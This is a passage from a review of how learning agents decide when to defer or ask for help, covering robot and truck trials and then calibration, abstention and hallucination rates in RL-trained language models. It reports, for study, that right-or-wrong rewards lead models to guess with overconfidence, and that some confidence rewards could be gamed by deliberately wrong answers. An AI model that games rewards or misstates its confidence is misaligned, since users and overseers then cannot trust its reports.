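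### A simulated truck with two thresholds

In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated truck to cross an intersection with a partly blocked view. Every second, the truck chooses "stop", "cruise" or "go" without human help. The reward is +10 for crossing and −10 for a collision. The crossing cars ignore the truck, which causes more collisions than real traffic would and makes differences between agents easier to measure.

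The agent consists of ten networks with randomised prior functions, each of which predicts the quantiles of the return. From them it computes two numbers for its preferred action, much as in the variance decomposition described earlier:

- For risk, it averages each quantile over the ten networks and takes the variance across quantiles.
- For unfamiliarity, it averages each network's quantiles and takes the variance across networks.

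If either number exceeds its threshold, the truck stops before the intersection. If it is too late to brake, the truck follows the agent's choice, because stopping in the middle would cause more collisions.

The table shows results across 1,000 test episodes and five training runs, in dense traffic like that the agents trained on. The thresholds are standard deviations of the return.

| Agent | Risk threshold | Unfamiliarity threshold | Collisions | Crossing time |
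|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | None | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble quantile network | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Most of the improvement over DQN came before the agent used any threshold. Tightening the risk threshold eliminated the remaining collisions but added 24 seconds to the crossing time. Adding the unfamiliarity threshold also eliminated them, and added less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the networks' estimates for them still differ. All five runs were tested on the same 1,000 episodes, so zero collisions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

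The researchers then raised the maximum speed of the crossing cars from 15 to 25 metres per second. Without an unfamiliarity threshold, collisions increased significantly with the cars' speed. A strict threshold prevented the increase, but more episodes ended with the truck still waiting after 100 seconds. A remote driver would be useful in those episodes, since the truck is safe but can't proceed.

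This is good evidence that an ensemble with randomised priors can detect a relevant change in traffic. But the change was easy to detect in one respect, because each car's speed is an input to the networks and no car in training went that fast. The inputs contain only each vehicle's position, speed and heading, so a flooded road would not change them. The study also didn't compare the truck with one that stops equally often but at random, which would also reduce collisions.

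The number of networks and the size of the random priors had little effect on performance in familiar traffic, so testing there would not reveal a poor ensemble. When there were too few networks or the priors were too small, the agent failed to recognise the dangerous fast cars. Training the ensemble took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for DQN.

### Disagreement about what to do

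Robots that learn by imitation often use DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner, called the novice, controls the robot some of the time. An expert supplies the correct action for the states it reaches, and the novice retrains on the enlarged dataset. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the novice act only if it meets two conditions:

‖ā − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and Var(a) ≤ χ

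Here ā is the average action of the novice's networks and Var(a) is the variance of their actions, which the researchers call doubt. Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, so an agent deciding whether to call an expert can use only the second.

The method assumes that experts keep away from danger, so states missing from their demonstrations are more likely to be close to a failure, and doubt serves as a warning. In a simulated pendulum task, Menda and colleagues tested each condition separately, with both set to approve the same share of states. The doubt condition mostly approved states near the training data, while the other approved scattered states where the novice and the expert happened to agree.

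Doubt misses situations that are familiar but delicate, such as moving a fork close to somebody's mouth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore combined it with an estimate of risk. Their robot policy also learns by imitation, but a separate Q-function learns the discounted probability that the policy will complete the task:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

The robot hands over control when either uncertainty or risk exceeds its threshold. An unfamiliar state triggers a handover regardless of risk, so the robot relies on the Q-function only in states that resemble its training data. This avoids the errors that an ordinary value-based agent makes by acting on extrapolated values, provided that the ensemble detects when a state is unfamiliar.

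The supervisor sets a budget instead of two thresholds. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score over the states the robot has visited. In similar states, at least one of the two conditions is then met on 1% to 2% of steps, depending on how often they coincide. The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. Because this risk limit is stricter than the one for handing over, control doesn't flip back and forth.

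The robot completed every attempt at a simulated task and at routing a physical cable when help was available during use. Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while doing a concentration task of their own. Compared with the next best method, the robots performed 80% better and the people performed 58% better on their own task. The participants also reported less mental load and frustration.

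### Why disagreement over actions asks too often

A robot can grasp a cup in several ways. Suppose half the members of an ensemble would move the gripper 10 cm to the left and the other half would move it 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², so the robot asks for help even though either movement would succeed. Menda and colleagues ruled this case out by assuming that the expert mostly does a task in one way.

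Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, compare outcomes instead of movements. Their robot arm uses a diffusion policy, a generative model that learned from 100 demonstrations per task and can propose many different movements. Before acting, the system works through these steps:

1. It samples ten plans from the policy and predicts the result of each with a learned model of the environment.
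2. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, describes the results in words and merges those that mean the same.
3. The model gives a probability to each result and to "none of the above".
4. The system keeps every option whose probability exceeds a cutoff, which conformal prediction sets so that the kept options include all the correct ones at least 85% of the time.

If one result remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over physically. Ten different grasps that all put the cup in the left bin count as one result, so they don't trigger a request.

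The researchers ran 40 trials per task, 20 with clear instructions and 20 with ambiguous ones. The table gives the average share of steps that needed human intervention. For the middle column, a person watched the robot and decided when to step in.

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | Person decides | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical arm, cup into a bin | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Physical arm, block into a hole | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
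| Simulation, nut onto a peg | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.058 |

EnsembleDAgger needed roughly three to five times as much intervention as the proposed method on all three tasks, but the tasks suit the proposed method. The demonstrations deliberately included two ways of doing each task, and half of the instructions were ambiguous, an ambiguity that no measure of action variance can resolve. Yuan and colleagues also count a clarifying question as a single step, however long the person takes to answer. On the block task, the difference between rates of 0.05 and 0.06 is too small to matter, but the person in the middle column had to watch the robot constantly, and the rate leaves out that effort.

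The conformal guarantee here holds only if the data are exchangeable and the predicted results and their descriptions are correct. A new kind of obstacle could violate both conditions.

### Acting on stalled progress

A robot can also watch whether its attempt is getting anywhere. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a physical arm that is still learning by reinforcement learning, under a supervisor who can correct it. A value network estimates V, which runs from 0 at the start of a task to 1 at completion. The trigger adds up how far the recent gains in V fall short of an expected gain ε:

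R = (1 − V) · Σ wⁱ · (ε − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in V i steps ago, and the weight w is below 1, so older steps count less. If V stays at 0.4 for five steps and ε is 0.02, R is 0.6 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.06, ignoring the weights. If V rises by 0.02 at every step, R is zero. One bad moment, such as a slip while gripping, affects R less than a long stall.

When a learned prediction of R is high enough, a recovery policy takes control instead of a person. The policy looks up a similar past failure and steers towards a promising state that the robot reached after that failure. A human operator can still step in.

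Over five tasks, Deng and colleagues' method put 14.6% of training steps under human control, compared with 34.3% for a method in which the operator makes every correction. Success after training was 88%, compared with 81%, but chance could easily produce that difference with 100 evaluation episodes per method (20 per task). On two of the tasks, removing the trend-based trigger raised human control from 11.1% to 16.9%.

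*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same laboratory, again found a reduction in human work but did not repeat the gain in success. On a partly different set of tasks, the same two methods both succeeded in 83.67% of episodes, while human control fell from 54.03% to 18.84%. UniIntervene's rates of human control are identical in both papers on the two tasks that clearly recur, so the second comparison probably reuses some of the earlier runs.

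Lin and colleagues argue that a fixed trigger becomes unsuitable as the policy improves, because help that prevents failures early on later deprives the policy of practice. Their new agent learns during training whether to leave the policy in control or call one of two automatic helpers, and it regularly makes the policy work unassisted to test its ability. Human control fell to 0.77% of steps, although some form of assistance was still active on 56%. In a ring-transfer task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

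The study also tested a version that chose between the policy and the helpers with fixed probabilities, which is close to a random-request baseline. It succeeded in 75% of ring transfers and 80% of towel folds, against 88% and 85% for the learned version. With 60 episodes per task, this is only modest evidence that the learned version timed its requests better, and the two versions may have used different amounts of help.

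Stalled value does not measure epistemic uncertainty, because progress can stop when the task is hard or the gripper slips, as well as when a state is unfamiliar. A value network may also predict rising value in an unfamiliar state, in which case the trigger would not fire. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value estimate makes the trigger fire too early or too late. The trigger also fires only after several steps of failure, which is acceptable when a robot is folding a towel badly but not when it is about to fall down a shaft.

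### Learning when a request pays

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, whose simulations were described earlier, also tested its alerts on twenty people supervising a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Conventional planning software steered the robot, and reinforcement learning trained only the policy that decided when to alert the supervisor. That policy learned from 134 recorded episodes in simulation, with rewards for exploring new ground and a much larger reward when an alert led to help and then to progress. It also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how useful an intervention would be.

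Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions in random order while also checking the robot's object detections. In the fixed-threshold condition, the robot raised an alert if it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
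| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Time to recover after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in recovery time and trust were not statistically significant. The others were, and they favoured the learned alerts.

A robot that makes progress after an alert might have freed itself on its own, so the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0 m²). None of the other robot trials measured the benefit of a request so directly. The policy learned from recorded failures to predict whether help will be useful, but it has no special way of recognising new kinds of failure.

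### A helper who is slow, busy or tired

Hoque and colleagues include the delay of each handover in their measure of the burden on a supervisor:

burden = C · (L + I)

The burden is C × (L + I), where C is the number of handovers, L is the time lost in switching control to the person and back, and I is the number of steps the person controls per handover. The earlier agent hands over 100 steps of a 500-step run. If L is 10 steps, eighty handovers of 1.25 steps each give a burden of 900, while five handovers of 20 steps each give 150. A trigger that keeps switching on and off can therefore impose several times the burden of a steady one with the same request rate.

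Participants in the Spot study found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and the object checks. They said alerts helped most when they were busy with the checks, because they no longer had to keep watching the robot. In the study's simulations, the helper responded immediately, but real supervisors may respond late or ignore an alert.

The quality of help also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Under the deferral rule from the first section, an agent that is right 75% of the time and is penalized 0.02 for asking should ask a helper who is right 83% of the time but not one who is right 72% of the time, even though the agent's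 own uncertainty is the same in both cases.

Mou and colleagues trained a classifier that tracks how well the expert has recently handled the cases it deferred. The tests used simulated experts and no robots. On an image-classification task, with experts whose accuracy drifted like that of three real annotators, the classifier was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning the typical pattern of drift, since withholding all feedback about the expert lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

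A system that rarely defers can't detect that a tired expert has recovered, because it receives the expert's answers only when it defers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. Similarly, UniIntervene++ uses unassisted test periods to check whether the robot has improved.

### What small trials can establish

Twenty participants are enough to detect large average effects when each tries every condition, as in the Spot study. Forty robot trials are enough to distinguish an intervention rate of 0.26 from one of 0.05, if the rate doesn't vary too much between trials, but they are too few to estimate success rates precisely. The policy-steering system's final success rate of 85% on the cup task (34 of 40 trials) is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 93%.

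Trials of this size provide almost no evidence about rare disasters. Even 40 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of 7%. The Spot study observed each condition for 200 minutes in total, so a failure that happens once in 100 hours had about a 3% chance of appearing. Ten-minute sessions also can't show whether supervisors stop responding to alerts after a month, and the participants, mostly novices, may not behave like trained operators.

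Ranking families of reinforcement learning methods from these trials is also hard, because the trials differ in how the policy learned, what triggered the request for help and who helped.

| Trial | How the policy learned | Trigger | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Return spread or disagreement about values | None, the truck stops |
| Menda and colleagues | Imitation | Disagreement about actions | Simulated expert |
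| Hoque and colleagues | Imitation | Disagreement about actions or low chance of success | People |
| Yuan and colleagues | Imitation | Several acceptable results, or none | People |
| Deng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Stalled value | Recovery policy, with people in reserve |
| *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* | Conventional planning software | Learned value of an alert | People |

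None of these trials combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a trigger based on epistemic uncertainty and a human helper. The simulated truck comes closest, but it stops automatically instead of calling a person. Researchers could test the combination directly by replacing the stop with a call to a remote driver and comparing this truck with one that makes the same number of calls, of the same length, at random times.

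## Language models trained by policy gradient: confidence, abstention and asking

Language models are the most widely used agents trained with policy-gradient methods, so they test these methods on a far larger scale than games or robots do. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy assigns a probability to every possible token. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token in a large body of text. Reinforcement learning then shifts the same probabilities towards answers that earn a reward.

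### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

For mathematics, code and factual questions, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program awards 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this training, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose three of ten answers are right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.3, so before rescaling, each right answer has an advantage of 0.7, while the wrong answers and the abstention each have −0.3. Training therefore makes both the wrong answers and the abstention less likely.

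If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing does as badly as abstaining only when the guess has no chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

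If an error loses 1 point, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better. More generally, with a penalty of t/(1 − t), answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating t in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to different penalties. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and developers have an incentive to do well on those benchmarks.

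### Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers

A language model has three signals that could trigger deferral. The first is the probability of the answer's tokens. Like a small agent's action probabilities, it doesn't separate randomness from ignorance. It is also split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "12 May" and "May 12". In models that reason first, it is measured too late, because the model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning and then writes that answer with near certainty.

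A language model's stated confidence is a number or phrase in its output, such as "70%". The model writes it as an action like any other, so its meaning depends on what training rewarded. At best, it equals the probability that the answer is right, which combines the effects of ignorance and randomness without separating them.

Disagreement across repeated answers is measured by asking the model the same question several times and comparing the meanings of its replies. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one researcher's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, so the disagreement was a good sign that it didn't know. But when they asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one.

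Repeated answers from a language model all come from one set of weights, so disagreement among them measures how widely the policy spreads its answers. An ensemble's disagreement looks similar but comes from separately trained networks that could have learned different things. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning for a high average reward can also remove the spread by putting most of the probability on a single output. A model that gives the same wrong date a hundred times shows no disagreement.

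None of the three signals is designed to measure epistemic uncertainty, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that language models lack a mechanism for separating missing knowledge from inherent ambiguity. This hardly matters when the question is about someone's birthday, because the date is fixed and all the uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. A calibrated probability of being correct then works as well as an epistemic score. The distinction matters when the question is ambiguous or its answer is random. An epinet might supply the missing estimate in those cases, but it beat large ensembles at predicting labels, and generating text is much harder.

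### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues explain that if a model consistently gave too much probability to the statements it rated likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, and training would normally have made that change already.

But calibration doesn't prevent errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a calibrated pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. No pattern links a person to a date, so the model can only spread its probability over many dates.

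OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave early evidence that reinforcement learning damages this calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint its plots for multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right, but afterwards they matched less closely.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured stated confidence instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

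To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the researchers sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting larger groups more. AUROC here is the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. RLCR is the researchers' own method, described below. The classifier is a second network of the same size, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

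| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks accuracy | Other tasks AUROC | Other tasks ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
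| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model's stated confidence was useless for deferral. Its accuracy was 63%, its ECE 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, which is what a model would get by claiming to be about 100% sure of every answer. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the pretrained model's only because it got more answers right. On the other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, its calibration was worse.

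The pretrained model's stated confidence was also far too high. This doesn't contradict the GPT-4 result, because pretraining rewards a model for accurate token probabilities, not for stating an accurate percentage confidence in its answer.

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's token probabilities had the highest AUROC, but their ECE was almost as bad as that of its stated confidence. Here again, a score ranked answers well without being calibrated, and a designer could have used it with a percentile threshold. But in a second experiment, where the model was trained on mathematics, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, even on familiar problems.

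*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also found that RLVR makes models overconfident in wrong answers, this time in mathematics and code. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions on which training for reasoning often made models worse at abstaining.

### A reward for accurate confidence

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

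R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. A right answer with q = 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward has slope 2(p − q) with respect to q, so it rises while q is below p, falls once q is above p, and is highest at q = p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. At p = 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

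With accurate confidence, the expected reward simplifies to p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not give this incentive. An honest answer with p = 0.6 would earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, the maximum. Adding C makes the honest answer the better choice under the Brier score, but not under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, where it would earn about −0.07 and the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives general conditions under which a model can't gain from this strategy. It also describes rewards that deliberately favour underconfidence, which could suit an agent whose errors do more harm than its requests for help.

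RLCR still rewards answering more than abstaining, since "I don't know" with zero confidence earns 0 and an honest 30% guess earns 0.09 on average. Deferral therefore has to happen outside the model, in a program that compares the model's stated confidence q with a threshold. The user can change this threshold without retraining the model.

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward mattered more than the reasoning about uncertainty. The RLVR model still had an ECE of 0.34 when the researchers merely prompted it to reason about its uncertainty, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without that reasoning.

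On the other tasks, RLCR's ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA, but its AUROC was almost unchanged. Deferring the least confident tenth of answers should therefore transfer to new tasks better than deferring every answer below 80% confidence. These tasks were new only to the reinforcement learning stage. Pretraining had probably covered much of the trivia and mathematics, so the results provide little evidence about subjects absent from all of the model's training.

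RLCR's lead also depends on the task. After training on mathematics, it matched the separate classifier's ECE of 0.10 on familiar problems but had a lower AUROC, 0.67 against 0.78. A version first trained on examples of written uncertainty analysis did better on both measures, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%.

When the RLCR model answered each question several times, a vote weighted by its stated confidence chose the right answer more often than an ordinary majority vote. The model still sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers, especially on unfamiliar tasks.

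Later work disagrees about whether one reward can improve both accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that the training steps that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, and their method separates the two. It matched GRPO's accuracy and was better calibrated than the alternatives they tested. Their argument is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which identifies the best possible behaviour but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

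*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another obstacle, which is that reasoning models start out stating confidence within a narrow range, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model tries. If a model states "95%" for 99 answers in 100, training will rarely reinforce "40%", even when "40%" would have received a higher reward. The paper's remedy is to first train the model to state a wider range of confidence levels, based on its own repeated attempts at each question. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

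### A reward for abstaining

Developers can instead reward "I don't know" directly. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, then answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds t. This is Kalai and colleagues' error penalty on a different scale. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate abstention rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

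*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tested an extreme reward scheme in which abstaining earns as much as a right answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PoPQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On the PoPQA questions it still answered, its accuracy was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before the training. For GPQA, the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%.

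Random abstention would have left those accuracies unchanged, so the model was selecting questions it was likely to get wrong. Assuming its overall accuracy would otherwise have stayed the same, it would have correctly answered only about 8% of the PoPQA questions it declined and about 19% of the GPQA ones. This is better evidence of well-timed deferral than many of the game experiments gave. The reward doesn't explain the selectivity, though, because a model could have earned the maximum by abstaining on every question. Presumably the training didn't change the model's behaviour enough for that to happen.

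Even when a model abstains, its reply can contain false claims. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, which is about as close as a factual test gets to testing novelty detection. Of the 64 abstaining replies the researchers checked, 11 still contained false or invented statements about related concepts.

### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience tests the same behaviour in leading models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis built from 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The "hallucination rate" is

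wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October results of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

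These rates are not the percentage of a model's answers that are wrong. The table converts the October results into counts per 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy can be calculated from its rate and its net score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
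|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 650 | about 175 | about 175 | 21% |

A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model is well calibrated. Suppose a model correctly estimates that it has a 60% chance of being right on every question. Answering everything gives it a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains when it is wrong, but a net score of 20. Abstaining on everything reduces both to 0. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more often than Argon but had the higher net score, 54 against 46. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a fairly low hallucination rate of 26% in the 2025 test, but with an accuracy of only 16% it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

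The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon on the earlier version of the test, before the firm removed questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% on the earlier version to 50% on the new one. It is therefore safest to compare models on the same version, where the gap between the Gemini models and the others is far too large to come from chance variation in scoring.

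Nobody can trace that gap to one training algorithm, because the models also differ in pretraining data, size, rewards and instructions, and the companies don't publish enough detail to separate these causes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, attributes that model's progress to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. Results from smaller models show that how often a model abstains depends only loosely on what it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each accurately described 38.8% of the subjects, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

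### When to ask the user

A model that asks the user a question can still complete the task, whereas abstaining ends the exchange. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for "next Friday", and the model assigns a 60% probability to one date and 40% to another. If the reward is 1 for booking the right date and 0 for the wrong one, guessing the likelier date earns 0.6 on average. Asking first earns 1 − c, where c is the penalty for interrupting the user, so asking is better whenever c is below 0.4. But if the grader scores only the model's first reply, the question earns 0, and training will discourage it. To learn when to ask, the model needs to train with a real or simulated user who replies, and the reward needs to depend on how well the model completes the task after that reply.

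Confidence alone can't determine whom to ask. Suppose the same model is 60% sure of the year in which a little-known treaty took effect. The user presumably asked because they don't know, so asking them would incur the penalty c and gain nothing, whereas a search or a specialist could help. The model's confidence is 0.6 both here and in the earlier case, but the user can resolve only the earlier one.

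Repeated answers could separate ambiguous requests from gaps in the model's knowledge. The system would list the possible meanings of a request and have the model answer several times under each. If the answers agree within each meaning but differ between meanings, the user can say which meaning they intended. If the answers vary even within one meaning, the model lacks knowledge that the user may not have either. This works like the variance decomposition for ensembles, with meanings in place of models, and it fails in the same way when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The robot arm that chose between asking a question and requesting a takeover relied on a similar distinction.

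In longer tasks, the timing of a question also matters. An agent has to ask before it deletes files or sends a payment, but a reward given only at the end of the task provides little guidance about when it should have asked.
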